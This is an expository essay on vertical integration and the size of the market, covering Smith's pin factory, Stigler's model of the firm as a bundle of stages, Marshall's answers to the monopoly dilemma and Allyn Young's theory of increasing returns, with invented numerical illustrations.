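# Vertical integration, vertical disintegration and the size of the market

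## Smith's claim about the extent of the market

A firm is vertically integrated when it performs several successive steps in making and selling a product, some of which it could have left to other firms. A shirt company that spins its own yarn and weaves its own cloth is vertically integrated, while one that buys finished cloth and only sews is much less so. One of the oldest explanations of this difference is the size of the market, an idea that goes back to the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776). In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), the American economist George Stigler turned Smith's idea into a prediction that firms do most things for themselves while their industry is small, hand work over to specialists as it grows, and take the work back when it declines. The idea also bears on the newer question of whether an advanced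 AI system cut off from other producers would have to make everything for itself.

The first chapter of Smith's book, *Of the Division of Labor*, explains what people gain by splitting up work, using the example of a pin workshop. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, from drawing out the wire to putting the pins into paper. Smith had seen a shop where ten men divided these among themselves and made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Alone and untrained, none of them could have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. Smith attributed the gain to practice at a single task, the time saved by not changing tools and places, and machines, which people are more likely to invent when they concentrate on one operation.

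A workshop that makes 48,000 pins a day needs buyers for them. The historian of economics Alessandro Roncaglia (2026) illustrates this with round numbers in *Adam Smith and the Moral Foundations of Political Economy*. If a lone worker makes ten pins a day and a workshop of ten makes 50,000, the workforce has grown tenfold and output 5,000-fold, so sales must grow 5,000-fold too. Smith's own figures allow any multiple from 2,400 to 48,000, but even at the lowest, a village that wants a few dozen pins a week cannot support the workshop.

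In the third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith argues that people specialise because they can exchange what they make for what others make, so they have little reason to specialise where there is little chance to exchange. A porter can earn a living only in a great town, since even an ordinary market town hardly gives him steady work. In the Scottish Highlands, where families lived miles apart, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own household. A country carpenter also built cabinets, wheels, ploughs and carts. A nailer could not make a living in the Highlands, because at a thousand nails a day for three hundred days he would make 300,000 nails a year and could not sell even one day's output.

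According to Adam Smith, the market in the Highlands was too small to support specialised nailmakers, which lowered productivity. He reported that a blacksmith who had never specialised in nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had worked only at nailmaking made more than 2,300.

Smith used "the extent of the market" to mean the total quantity that buyers will take, which depends on transport as well as on the number of people nearby. He estimated that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty waggons and four hundred horses. William Playfair, who edited The Wealth of Nations in 1805, thought a waggon could carry eight tons rather than Smith's four, though the roads had improved in the meantime. Even at eight tons each, it would take twenty-five waggons to match the ship. Because ships could carry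 so much more, Smith expected trades to subdivide first along coasts and navigable rivers, and only much later inland.

Smith thought that the seasons, as well as the size of the market, limited the division of labour. The spinner and the weaver were almost always different people, but the ploughman, the sower and the reaper were often the same person, because their work falls at different times of year and nobody could fill a year with any one of these jobs. A larger market for corn would not change that.

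### Workers, stages and firms

A stage is one distinct operation in making and selling a product. For a shirt, the stages are spinning cotton into yarn, weaving the yarn into cloth, cutting and sewing the cloth, and selling the shirt. "Division of labour" can mean three things here. It can mean that in the sewing room one worker cuts and another attaches sleeves. It can mean that one company runs separate spinning, weaving and sewing departments, each with its own people and machines. Or it can mean that a spinning company sells yarn to a weaving company, which sells cloth to a shirtmaker.

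Smith moved between these senses without marking the change. In the pin workshop, labour is divided among workers under one roof. The labourer's woollen coat, in the same chapter, passes through the hands of a shepherd, sorter, comber, dyer, spinner, weaver, fuller and dresser, and the merchants and carriers between them may work in distant parts of the country. Smith did notice that this wider division is harder to see, because each branch of a large trade employs so many people that one workhouse could not hold them all. Karl Marx later gave a section of *Capital Volume One* to the difference between division of labour in a manufacture and in society. Roncaglia makes a similar distinction and links the two by explaining that new firms and trades arise when existing firms move some of their activities outside.

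The theory links vertical disintegration to the size of the market. A shirtmaker that closes its spinning room and buys yarn from another firm has vertically disintegrated. The yarn company is a specialised supplier, a firm that performs one stage of production and sells the output to many others.

Whether the change pays depends on cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spinning frame costs £1,000 a year to own, however much it spins, and that cotton and labour cost £1 for each kilo of yarn. Average cost is total cost divided by output, so for *q* kilos a year it is 1,000/*q* + 1 pounds per kilo. A shirtmaker who sells 4,000 shirts a year, each using a quarter of a kilo, needs 1,000 kilos of yarn and spins it at £2 a kilo. At 10,000 kilos the cost is £1.10, and at 50,000 it is £1.02. Economists call this fall in average cost as output rises "increasing returns". Doubling output to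 100,000 kilos saves only one more penny a kilo, so the minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which average cost has fallen about as far as it will, is around 50,000 kilos. That is enough yarn for 200,000 shirts, or for fifty shirtmakers of this size.

A specialised spinner who served all fifty could therefore make yarn for 98 pence a kilo less than each of them can. The shirtmakers may save less than that, because each has to find the spinner, agree terms, check the yarn and enforce the bargain if it is bad or late. The cost of doing all this is the transaction cost. If it is 30 pence a kilo, buying can still be cheaper. If it is more than 98 pence, the shirtmaker does better to keep spinning at £2.

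Cotton spinning had a modest minimum efficient scale, at least in late Victorian England. The English economist Alfred Marshall reported in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that a comparatively small spinning mill could keep the best machines known constantly at work, so a large mill was only several small mills under one roof. Some spinners who enlarged their works preferred to integrate vertically by adding a weaving department instead of more spindles.

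### The monopoly dilemma

Smith's claim is awkward for the theory of competition, as the yarn numbers show. A spinner who makes 10,000 kilos a year has an average cost of £1.10 a kilo, while a rival who makes 50,000 has an average cost of £1.02. The rival can charge £1.06 and earn four pence on every kilo, but the smaller spinner loses four pence at that price. Customers go to the rival, whose average cost falls further as the smaller firm's rises. If average cost stopped falling at 50,000 kilos, the process would stop too, and a market for five million kilos would have room for a hundred spinners of that size. But Smith gave no reason why average cost should stop falling. A bigger output always seems to permit a finer division of tasks and more specialised machines.

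Stigler saw a dilemma in Smith's claim that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. If the claim is true, industries should typically end up as monopolies, but if industries are typically competitive, the claim is false or unimportant. Neither option was attractive, because plenty of important industries were competitive, yet it seemed obvious that the Highlanders would have been better off if each had not had to do his own baking and brewing. The economists of the century after Smith, among them David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill, accepted increasing returns in manufacturing and, according to Stigler, ignored the conditions needed for competition to last.

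Marshall would give up neither increasing returns nor competition, and Stigler found in the *Principles* three theories that allow an economist to keep both.

External economies are the best known of these. Marshall divided the savings from large-scale production into internal economies, which depend on the resources and management of the individual firm, and external economies, which depend on the general development of the industry. He thought the most important external economies came from the growth of related trades that help one another, often in the same district. Another source was trade newspapers, which give small manufacturers knowledge that once only firms with well-paid agents in distant places could get. A small shirtmaker in a cotton town benefits from these savings as much as a large one, so costs can fall as the industry grows without giving the biggest firm an advantage.

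Marshall's next answer was that able businessmen grow old. The *Principles* describes a capable founder whose success brings him credit, which lets him buy more machines and hire better staff, and whose costs fall with each expansion. If this could go on for a hundred years, he and one or two others like him would divide the whole trade between them. But the founder tires or dies and less energetic people take over, much as the tallest trees in a forest eventually lose vitality and younger ones replace them. By the later editions Marshall had to qualify this heavily. He wrote that great joint-stock companies, which are owned by shareholders, "often stagnate, but do not readily die", and that the rule that businesses rise and fall like trees was by then "far from universal".

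The remaining answer is that firms find it hard to sell more. Many goods that are much cheaper to make on a large scale are specialities that suit particular tastes or win favour slowly, so each firm has its own circle of customers and can enlarge it only with time and expense. Each firm therefore faces its own falling demand curve and must lower its price to sell more. Suppose a shirtmaker sells 4,000 shirts at £10 that cost £8 each to make. Doubling output might cut the cost to £7.50, but if the firm must lower its price to £7 to sell them all, it makes a loss. Marshall thought it almost inevitable that few trades would combine large savings from size with easy selling. Plain goods such as calico and steel rails do sell easily in bulk, but large firms in those trades had already gained most of the savings that size could bring.

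### Why economists dropped Marshall's answers

By the time Stigler wrote, economists had largely abandoned all three. External economies seemed vague compared with the cost curves of a single firm, which economists for a time believed to be concrete and definite. The economist Frank Knight also raised a substantive objection, that savings external to one industry may be, and perhaps must be, internal to another. If shirtmakers get cheaper yarn because spinning has grown, the saving arises inside the spinning firms, and spinning should then tend to monopoly. This only moves the problem back one stage, and a monopolist spinner need not pass the saving on to the shirtmakers. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, Allyn Young (1928) had already argued, as part of his own account of increasing returns, that the internal economies of separate firms do not add up to all external economies.

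The argument that founders' deaths prevent monopoly was less successful, and rightly so. It was hard to fit into theories of an unchanging economy. That objection concerns only convenience, but Stigler also had better ones. If size brings savings as large as Marshall described, a firm might reach monopoly without brilliant management in every generation. It could also grow quickly by merging with its rivals instead of expanding slowly on its own.

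The falling demand curve went out of favour because it contradicted perfect competition, the model in which each firm is too small to affect the price. That model became the standard, and economists gave up the part of Marshall's work that did not fit it, though nobody had shown that he was wrong about specialities. When others rediscovered the falling demand curve in the 1930s, they used it to study the behaviour of single firms and did not apply it to the growth of whole industries.

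Historians of economics have since objected to the way Stigler told this story. Hart (2021), in *Marshall's External Economies*, calls it a fundamental misunderstanding to treat external economies as a device for reconciling competition with increasing returns, though Stigler did allow that Marshall had not created the three theories only for this purpose. Roncaglia objects more broadly that competition and increasing returns clash only in a static theory, where a firm picks one scale of output from several available at the same moment, whereas Smith was describing markets and methods that change together over time. These objections may well be right as readings of Smith and Marshall, but they do not explain why so many industries with falling costs have kept so many firms, since a firm with lower costs than its rivals can undersell them in a changing economy too.

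Stigler thought the neglect had lasted. In a 1976 talk, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *What Were Adam Smith's Biggest Failures?*, he counted the division of labour among Smith's failures that ought to have been successes. He said economists constantly cite the pin factory but almost never use it, because there is "scarcely such a theory" to use.

Stigler's own attempt at one, twenty-five years earlier, started from the separate stages of production. Both the dilemma and Marshall's replies leave these out, because they treat the firm as making one thing at one average cost. A shirtmaker spins, weaves, sews and sells, and each stage has its own cost. Spinning may not become cheap until a firm makes yarn for 200,000 shirts, while sewing may reach its lowest cost with a dozen machines, so a firm far too small to spin well can be the right size to sew. Stigler complained that economists had worked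 hard on how much a firm produces but had taken what it does as given. To say how many shirtmakers there will be, one first has to know which stages a shirtmaker should perform.

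## Stigler's model of a firm as a bundle of stages

Stigler divided a firm into stages according to its activities. It buys and stores materials, turns them into semi-finished and then finished goods, stores and sells the output, and gives its customers credit. Economists usually describe a firm by what it buys and sells, using a production function to relate, for example, the number of shirts a shirtmaker produces to the cotton, labour and machines it uses. In Stigler's model, the shirtmaker can hand its selling or lending over to a specialist just as it can its spinning, because each is a separate stage.

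### One cost curve for each stage

Stigler drew an average-cost curve for each stage and put them all on one diagram. To do so, he assumed that a stage's cost depends only on how much of that stage the firm performs, and that the amount of each stage is in fixed proportion to final output. For example, if every shirt takes a quarter of a kilo of yarn, one can state the cost of spinning per shirt, and likewise the costs of sewing and selling. Adding the curves gives the average cost of a finished shirt.

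Stigler expected average cost to fall continuously as output rises in some stages, rise continuously in others, and follow a U shape in others still. The table extends the shirt example, again with invented numbers. Spinning still costs £1,000 a year plus 25 pence a shirt. The average cost of sewing is U-shaped, because a bigger sewing room spreads its overheads but becomes hard to supervise. The average cost of selling rises steadily, because each extra buyer is harder to find.

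| Shirts a year | Spinning | Sewing | Selling | Total with own yarn | Total with bought yarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £1.25 | £4.90 | £1.10 | £7.25 | £6.33 |
| 2,000 | £0.75 | £4.60 | £1.20 | £6.55 | £6.13 |
| 3,000 | £0.58 | £4.57 | £1.30 | £6.45 | £6.20 |
| 4,000 | £0.50 | £4.60 | £1.40 | £6.50 | £6.33 |

Stigler's answer to the monopoly dilemma was that a firm with one falling-cost stage does not grow until it owns the industry, because rising costs in its other stages limit its size. Spinning gets cheaper with every extra shirt, for example, but a shirt maker that spins its own yarn does best at about 3,000 shirts. Beyond that, the added costs of sewing and selling outweigh the savings from spinning.

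A separate spinning firm, with no shirts to sew or sell, could run the frame at full capacity. Stigler argued that the shirtmaker still does its own spinning because the industry may be too small to keep such a firm in business. Similarly, there may be too few sales to support a specialised merchant, too little of a by-product to support someone who would make something of it, or too little demand for market news to support a trade journal. Until there is enough business for a specialist, each firm has to do the work itself and bear the high cost.

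### When a specialist takes over

As the industry grows, the shirtmakers together come to need enough yarn to support one firm that only spins. They then close their spinning rooms and all buy their yarn from the new firm.

At first this spinner is a monopolist, but Stigler pointed out that it cannot charge more than the shirtmakers' own cost of spinning, since they would go back to doing it themselves. A shirtmaker producing 3,000 shirts a year spins 750 kilos at £2.33 each. If dealing with a supplier costs 30 pence a kilo, the spinner can charge up to £2.03, even though yarn might cost it only about £1.03 to make. If it charges more, it loses every customer of that size. Bigger customers have a lower limit, since one that makes 8,000 shirts can spin at £1.50 a kilo and would pay no more than £1.20.

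Stigler expected more spinners to enter as the industry kept growing, until spinning was competitive too and its firms began to hand parts of their own work to other specialists. The last column of the table shows the shirtmaker's position once competition has brought the price of yarn close to its cost. Yarn now costs £1.32 a kilo including the cost of dealing, or 33 pence a shirt, however many shirts the firm makes, so a horizontal line replaces the falling curve on the diagram. The shirtmaker's total cost drops from £6.45 to £6.13 a shirt. Its best size drops from about 3,000 shirts to 2,000, because it no longer needs to spread the cost of a spinning frame over more shirts. The smaller firm also depends more on its supplier, because at 2,000 shirts its own yarn would cost it 75 pence a shirt instead of 58.

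The move from one spinner to many is the weakest step in the argument. If the average cost of spinning kept falling as output grew, the monopoly dilemma would return in the spinning trade. Competition requires either that the cost curve flatten at some size, as Marshall thought it did in cotton spinning, or that some other part of the spinner's business become more expensive as it grows. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, built a formal version of the model and concluded that Stigler gives no clear answer about monopoly among suppliers. In their version, if firms could grow without limit and the savings from size in making inputs never ran out, the cheapest arrangement would be one very large producer of each input and many firms buying from them. They think this is roughly what happens when an industry makes the same thing in the same way for long enough,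 and that only antitrust law prevents the last few mergers.

A firm need not entirely give up a stage with rising costs. In Stigler's example, a carmaker can make some of its engine castings without high costs and buy the rest from outside foundries, because each additional casting would cost more to make itself. Splitting a stage with falling costs this way would be the worst choice, since a shirtmaker that spins half its yarn still pays for the whole spinning frame. In the model of de Fontenay and Hogendorn, where two inputs both have increasing returns, every firm makes one input and buys the other.

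Stigler thought firms would start to buy some of the output of a rising-cost stage from other firms as their industry grew, but he did not explain why they could not do so earlier. A small foundry can cast a few engines cheaply, so it should be able to serve a small industry as well as a large one, as long as dealing with it does not cost too much.

### When one stage changes the cost of another

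Stigler then considered dropping his two simplifying assumptions. The assumption of fixed proportions holds fairly well for making the parts of a single product, but it fails for advertising, since a firm that sells twice as many shirts need not advertise twice as much. He thought dropping this assumption would complicate the diagram but not change the argument.

The assumption that the stages' costs are independent matters more. In practice, doing more of one stage often raises the cost of another. Machinery may be one cause, but management almost always is, since a manager who has to look after selling has less time for production. Other stages lower each other's costs. A steelworks that processes ingots while they are still hot avoids reheating them, and it can make new steel from the scrap left by its later stages.

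If stages raise one another's costs on balance, a firm that gives one up can do the others more cheaply and will usually make more of its final product. This is the opposite of the shrinking shirtmaker, and Stigler believed it was more common. His evidence came from Chapman and Ashton's study of the Lancashire cotton industry. In 1911, firms that both spun and wove had 47,634 spindles on average, while firms that only spun had 68,055. But firms that did both had more looms than firms that only wove, and he admitted that the question needed much more study. The comparison is also between different firms in the same year, so it cannot show that a firm grows after it gives up weaving.

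Where stages lower each other's costs, an outside supplier has to compete with the cost of doing both together. Ciliberto and Panzar (2009), in *Outsourcing and Vertical Integration in a Competitive Industry*, model this case, which they say Stigler left aside. In their model, a firm that makes both the input and the final product pays one fixed cost, which is lower than the combined fixed costs of a separate supplier and buyer. They expect such savings where a firm learns how to design the input by making the final product, and less often where the input is a standard item that anyone could make.

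Under these conditions the size of the industry no longer determines whether specialised firms can exist. Ciliberto and Panzar found that this depends on the ratio of demand for the input from buyers outside the industry to demand for the final product. Within a certain range of this ratio only integrated firms survive, and outside it specialised firms can exist too. A shirt industry of constant size could therefore start buying its yarn from specialists because sailmakers wanted more yarn.

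### The life of an industry

Stigler argued that, over the full life of an industry, firms should mostly give up stages. Many economists of the time believed instead that firms took over more stages as they grew. They had in mind companies like United States Steel, which mined its own ore and ran its own railways and ships. Stigler suspected that such views rested on half a dozen giant corporations.

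Stigler wrote that young industries are often "strangers to the established economic system". They need materials of a kind or quality that nobody sells, so they make their own. Their customers do not yet know how to use the product, and the firms cannot wait for them to work it out. No merchant specialises in the product, so the firms have to persuade buyers themselves. They design their own machines and often build them, and they have to find skilled workers, in the past often from abroad.

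Once an industry is large enough and has good prospects, other firms find it profitable to supply its materials and equipment, sell its product, use its by-products and even train its workers. Prospects matter because a supplier has to pay for its machines before the orders arrive. When the industry declines, its suppliers do too, and the surviving firms eventually have to take back work that no longer supports a separate business. Stigler illustrated the pattern with the makers of cotton textile machinery, and he compared company surveys from 1919 and 1937. He also acknowledged that firms integrate for other reasons, such as to escape a cartel's prices.

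Stigler's account of young industries combines newness and smallness. A new industry lacks suppliers because nobody yet knows what it needs, and this would be true even if it were large from the start. An old industry in decline is small again, but the knowledge of how to supply it still exists. Its suppliers may also last for some time after demand shrinks, because a spinner that has already bought its frames can keep going as long as the price of yarn covers cotton and wages. The return to self-supply should therefore be slower than the move away from it, which is consistent with Stigler's "eventually".

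Stigler conceded in a footnote that the link between growth and vertical disintegration is "not a wholly rigorous implication" of Smith's idea. Firms can also specialise by making fewer products. A company that makes shirts, sheets and sails might respond to a bigger market by dropping the sheets and sails, while still spinning, weaving and sewing for its shirts. Its labour would be more specialised, as Smith expected, but no stage would have passed to another firm. This makes the prediction harder to test, because an industry that grows without splitting up is not clear evidence against Smith.

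### More firms or bigger firms

The rule below is a simplified illustration of Stigler's argument about when a firm should stop making an input and start buying it. Stigler gave no formula, and the numbers here are invented. A stage has a fixed cost *F* of 120,000 a year and a variable cost of 5 per unit. Each firm needs *q* units a year. A supplier sells *Q* units in all and charges its average cost, and buying from it adds a transaction cost *t* of 80 per unit.

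Making the input costs *F*/*q* + 5 per unit, and buying it costs *F*/*Q* + 5 + *t*. The 5 appears on both sides and cancels out, so buying pays when

*F*/*q* − *F*/*Q* > *t*.

The left side is what the firms save by sharing one fixed cost, and the right side is what they pay to deal with an outsider. The table shows the cost per unit when each firm needs 1,000 units and when each needs 2,000.

| | Each firm needs 1,000 | Each firm needs 2,000 |
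|---|---|---|
| Making | 125 | 65 |
| Buying, two client firms | 145 | 115 |
| Buying, three client firms | 125 | 105 |
| Buying, four client firms | 115 | 100 |

When each firm needs 1,000 units, two firms are too few to support a supplier. With three firms, making and buying cost the same, and with four, buying is cheaper. When each firm needs 2,000 units, making is always cheaper. It costs 65, while buying costs more than 85 however many clients the supplier has, because the supplier's price cannot fall below its variable cost of 5.

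The limit is *F*/*t*, or 1,500 units. A firm that needs more than this already spreads the fixed cost over so many units that sharing it would save less than 80 a unit. Just below the limit, buying is cheaper only if the supplier has many clients. It takes at least six firms that need 1,200 units each, or at least sixteen that need 1,400 each.

So the total size of the market does not decide whether firms make or buy. Four firms that need 1,000 units each and two that need 2,000 each both add up to a market of 4,000 units, but the four buy and the two make. Growth favours suppliers when it brings in more firms, and favours making when the same firms get bigger. The reverse applies in decline. If two of the four firms close, the cost of buying rises to 145 and the other two take the stage back, as Stigler predicted. If all four survive at half their size, making costs 245 and buying 145, so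 they go on buying. His third phase therefore requires firms to leave the industry, not merely to shrink.

Bresnahan and Gambardella reached a similar result in a full model. They found that Smith's claim holds between firms if the extent of the market means the number of users, and that larger users reduce the division of labour. Arora, Vogt and Yoon (2009), in *Is the division of labor limited by the extent of the market?*, tested this on companies that design and engineer chemical plants for others. The number of these companies rose when there were more potential buyers, but not when the average buyer was larger. Large chemical firms could use their own engineers. When large firms accounted for more of the investment, small firms invested less. This reduced the number of specialised engineering firms, which discouraged small firms further.

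*Size, Trade, Technology and the Division of Labor* reports that larger manufacturing firms in the United States rely more on purchased inputs than smaller firms do, which seems to go against the rule. Part of the explanation may be that the rule assumes a fixed transaction cost per unit, whereas finding a supplier and drawing up a contract may cost about the same for a small order as for a large one. Suppose each firm pays 80,000 a year to deal with a supplier, however much it buys. At 1,000 units this is still 80 a unit, so nothing changes. At 2,000 units it is 40, and with four clients buying costs 60 a unit against 65 for making. In this version *q* drops out of the comparison, and buying is cheaper whenever the supplier has more than three clients, whatever their size. The advantage of making in big firms therefore depends on transaction costs that grow with the quantity bought, such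 as the cost of checking every delivery.

### Pricing power and learning

The rule assumes that the supplier charges only its average cost, but a sole supplier can charge more. With four clients that need 1,000 units each, its average cost is 35 a unit, but it can charge just under 45 without the clients going back to making the input themselves. At that price it keeps nearly all of the saving, so the clients have almost no reason to switch to buying. They may also fear that the price will rise further once they have sold their machines and lost the workers who ran them, since Stigler's ceiling on the price holds only while they can start again at the old cost. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirmed Stigler's prediction in a model where firms can enter freely and compete, but not where entry into the supplying industry is restricted.

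The rule also treats the cost of the stage as fixed, although a supplier may get better at it. Pillai and Kim argue in *General Purpose Technologies, Specialization, and Output Growth* that a company selling to many firms has more reason to improve an input than any one of those firms has. Whether it can do so cheaply depends on how much of the research carries over from one client to the next. They compare the supplier's research cost with what the clients would spend in total if each did its own research. Suppose improving a cutting tool takes 1,000 of general research, plus 100 to adapt the result to each factory. Ten factories working separately would spend 11,000, and one supplier would spend 2,000. Twenty factories would spend 22,000 and the supplier 3,000, so the supplier's cost falls from 18 to 14 per cent of the factories' total. In their model, when this percentage falls as more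 firms use the input, firms end up buying it from a specialist and output grows faster. When it rises, because the clients' problems differ too much, buying from a specialist cannot last.

One of their examples, from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, is the nineteenth-century machine tool industry in the north-eastern United States. Makers of firearms, sewing machines and bicycles all had to mill, bore, grind and plane metal. Machine shops attached to large textile and arms factories solved a problem for one product, found that the solution worked for others, and in time became independent companies that sold to many industries.

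The number of possible clients for a supplier therefore depends on how many industries use the input it sells and how many firms each industry has. Even a very young industry can buy its lathes from outside if older industries already need the same lathes. It lacks outside suppliers only for the materials, machines and skills that no other industry uses.

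## Young's account of increasing returns

Stigler's model takes the number and size of industries as given, but Young had tried to explain both twenty-three years earlier. Young, an American economist teaching in London, first presented his paper *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* as an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Glasgow in September 1928. He died the following March, before he could develop the theory further.

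In 1926 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa argued that economists need the theory of monopoly to analyse any market with increasing returns. According to Perälä's *Looking at the Other Side of the Coin* (2003), Young feared that people would take this to mean that increasing returns always end in monopoly. He thought economists were looking for increasing returns in the wrong place. Supply and demand curves suit a firm that makes the same thing every year in slowly growing quantities, but outside that firm new products appear, firms take on new tasks and new industries form.

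### Roundabout production

Smith believed that dividing labour leads to inventions because a workman who repeats one operation notices better ways of doing it. Young thought this missed the main point, which is that splitting a complicated job into simple steps allows machines to do some of them. Roundabout production means first making tools, machines and intermediate goods, and then using them to make the final product. This is profitable only if enough of the final product is to be made. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, when any heavy object will do, or to equip a factory with special presses and jigs (guides that hold a part and steer the tool) to build a hundred cars. Young thought Henry Ford's methods would lose money even at an output that many other carmakers would consider large.

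Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of jigs costs £200,000 and saves £100 of labour on each car. A carmaker building a hundred cars would spend £2,000 a car on jigs to save £100. The jigs break even at 2,000 cars, and at 100,000 they cost £2 a car.

The same reasoning applies to making the jigs. Suppose a machine for cutting them costs £500,000 and lowers the cost of each set from £200,000 to £150,000. A toolmaker who sells fewer than ten sets would lose money by buying it. One who sells twenty can supply them at £175,000 each, and at that price a carmaker needs to build only 1,750 cars to recover the cost of a set. Young called these savings secondary. He thought they matter little to firms that already spread the cost of their equipment over a very large output, but can matter a great deal to firms that would stop buying the equipment if it cost much more.

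Young concluded that savings of this kind depend on large production rather than on large-scale production, by which he meant production by large firms or large industries. The toolmaker in the example needs to sell twenty sets, whether to twenty carmakers or to one giant. The size of the carmaker does matter for the jigs, since each carmaker needs its own. Young answered that when no single firm is big enough to afford a roundabout method, a specialist can often use it for the whole industry. A firm that only presses car bodies could serve several carmakers that are each too small to own the presses.

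If this is right, managers cannot get the savings of mass production merely by reorganising their factories, although the fashionable talk of "rationalisation" in the 1920s suggested they could. Some commentators attributed the high output of American workers to better managers. Young replied that their only evidence was the high output itself. He thought the most important reason, apart from natural resources, was the size of the American home market, which had no internal tariffs. He gave no measurements for his own explanation either.

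### How one industry enlarges the market for another

A large market needs people who can afford to buy, and Young pointed out that what people can buy depends on what they can produce. A shoemaker, for example, buys shirts with the money earned from selling shoes. For a single industry the market lies outside it, but for the economy as a whole the size of the market is the volume of production, provided that the different kinds of production stay in proportion to one another. Young combined this with Smith's claim and concluded that the division of labour "depends in large part upon the division of labour".

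Young insisted that this was more than a tautology, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Shirtmakers sell 100,000 shirts a year to shoemakers for 50,000 pairs of shoes, so a pair costs two shirts. Then a specialised weaving firm starts supplying cheaper cloth, and the shirtmakers offer 150,000 shirts. A pair of shoes now costs two and a half shirts, so the shirtmakers get 60,000 pairs. The market for shoes has grown by a fifth, although the population is the same and nobody in the shoe trade has invented anything.

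Suppose that a workshop that only stitched soles would cost as much to run each year as making 5,500 pairs of shoes, and would save a tenth of the cost of every pair. Nobody opens it when shoemakers make 50,000 pairs a year, because it would save the cost of only 5,000, but at 60,000 pairs it would save the cost of 6,000, so someone does. Shoes become cheaper to make and shoemakers offer more of them, so the market for shirts grows too, and may now be large enough to support a firm that makes only buttons.

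So specialisation in weaving led to specialisation in shoemaking, a separate event in a different trade. This need not have happened, so the statement is not a tautology. If the shoemakers had little use for extra shirts, 150,000 shirts might fetch only 45,000 pairs of shoes. The market for shoes would then shrink, and the stitching workshop would not open.

Young himself stated the condition that demand must be elastic, in the special sense that people who offer more of their own product get more of other products in exchange. He saw no limit to the expansion as long as this holds and returns keep increasing, even with a constant population and no new scientific discoveries. Sandilands (2000), in *Perspectives on Allyn Young in Theories of Endogenous Growth*, sums up the idea by saying that a major source of growth is growth itself.

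Young also listed obstacles. Demand for some goods soon becomes inelastic, though their makers may still gain from cheaper machines and materials, and so free workers for other trades. Some raw materials are scarce. Progress comes in jumps, because the next step is often expensive and has to wait until the expected gains are large enough, as the stitching workshop did. Young offered no statistics, but *Growth and the Fragmentation of Production* (Boehm and Oberfield, 2022) found signs of such links between industries in India after the tariff cuts of the 1990s.

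### The industrial dictator

In the example, each trade waits for another to grow. Young thought that an "industrial dictator, with foresight and knowledge" could speed up this process somewhat, but could not "reap the fruits of a half-century's ordinary progress in a few years". He gave two reasons for this limit.

One obstacle is that people resist change. They have to learn new trades and habits, many have to move, and old communities break up. The other is that accumulating capital takes time. A society makes its machines with labour that could have made consumer goods, so the output of one good falls before the output of the other rises, as Young explained in a mathematical note at the end of the paper. Accumulating capital faster raises the cost, for reasons he called technical and psychological but did not explain. Presumably machine shops can only expand so fast, and people will only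 tolerate so much waiting. Workers who learned faster would shorten the retraining, but they would still have to build the machines that make other machines, and then the machines themselves.

Young thought it contrary to common sense to suppose that the high costs of progress might cancel its gains. He wrote that a mountain climber picks a pace to suit his strength and the slope, but it does not follow that the climber might as well have stayed at the foot.

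The half-century is a guess that Young did not support with a calculation. It applies to a country that has to work out its own improvements. Young did not discuss a country that could buy machines and copy methods from a richer neighbour, which might progress faster.

### From one trade to many industries

Young used the printing trades to illustrate what growth does to an industry. The successors of the early printers include today's printers and the makers of wood pulp, various kinds of paper, inks and their ingredients, and type and the metal for it. Other industries handle the technical side of illustrations or build tools and machines for all these trades. Many of these industries' suppliers also sell to quite different industries. Not all of these industries split off from printing shops, since Europe had paper mills before printing presses. Some may already have existed and become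 larger and more specialised as printing grew.

As specialised firms take over its work, the original firm loses its identity. Its successors make the savings it used to make internally, along with new ones. Young thought that by far the most important savings came from roundabout methods, whose cost specialists can spread over the output of a whole industry. Splitting up also lets managers specialise, although he warned against overstating this advantage, and it lets each stage move to the place that suits it best. One stage may need to be near its raw material or cheap power, and another near a large city, whereas a firm that does everything in one place has to compromise.

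Young knew that many people regarded integration as the natural result of growing output. He agreed that it obviously was under some conditions, but knew of "no satisfactory statement of just what those particular conditions are". He held that growth was typically accompanied by the opposite process, which he called industrial differentiation. His only example was printing, and he said he would give no more because he did not want the paper to read like an index to a census of production. Someone who believed in integration could have cited steel and oil companies as counterexamples.

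Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, later offered one way to fill the gap that Young left. He agrees with Young about the long-run tendency, and attributes the large integrated companies of the past to a temporary imbalance, in which technology required a steady, closely coordinated flow of materials before markets could provide it.

### Young's later readers

Economists have mostly used Young's address to explain the growth of whole countries. In the 1940s and 1950s Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Ragnar Nurkse, two founders of development economics, asked why growth fails to start. In Rosenstein-Rodan's best-known example, a new shoe factory in a poor country cannot sell its shoes because its workers want many things besides shoes. If many different factories opened together, their workers could buy one another's goods, so he called for a "big push" of coordinated investment. Perälä points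 out that the obstacles in these theories, such as inelastic demand and investments worth making only on a large scale, are cases where the conditions that Young's process needs are not met.

In the 1980s Paul Romer began to model the link between specialisation and growth mathematically. He remarked in *Growth based on increasing returns due to specialization* (1987) that the idea was old but nobody had fully worked it out in a model of growth over time. Aghion and Howitt trace his later model, in which productivity rises with the variety of specialised intermediate products, back to Young.

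Sandilands, in *Solovian and New Growth Theory from the Perspective of Allyn Young*, thinks such models miss something, because in them growth comes from supplying more inputs and knowledge. Young cared more about whether the market was large enough to make existing knowledge worth using. Farmers in poor countries, for example, know about tractors but keep their oxen until a tractor is profitable.

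Nicholas Kaldor, who took notes at Young's lectures in London, later emphasized Verdoorn's law, which holds that productivity grows faster where output grows faster. The law is roughly what one would expect if Young was right. Chandra and Sandilands, in *Nicholas Kaldor, Increasing Returns and Verdoorn's Law*, call the evidence for it "at best mixed".

### Economies of scale and economies of specialisation

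Stigler wanted a theory of the firm rather than of countries. He found Young's position persuasive, but complained that Young had avoided the hard part by declaring the firm, and perhaps the industry, too small as a unit of analysis. Young's address did not explain how firms with falling costs go on competing with one another.

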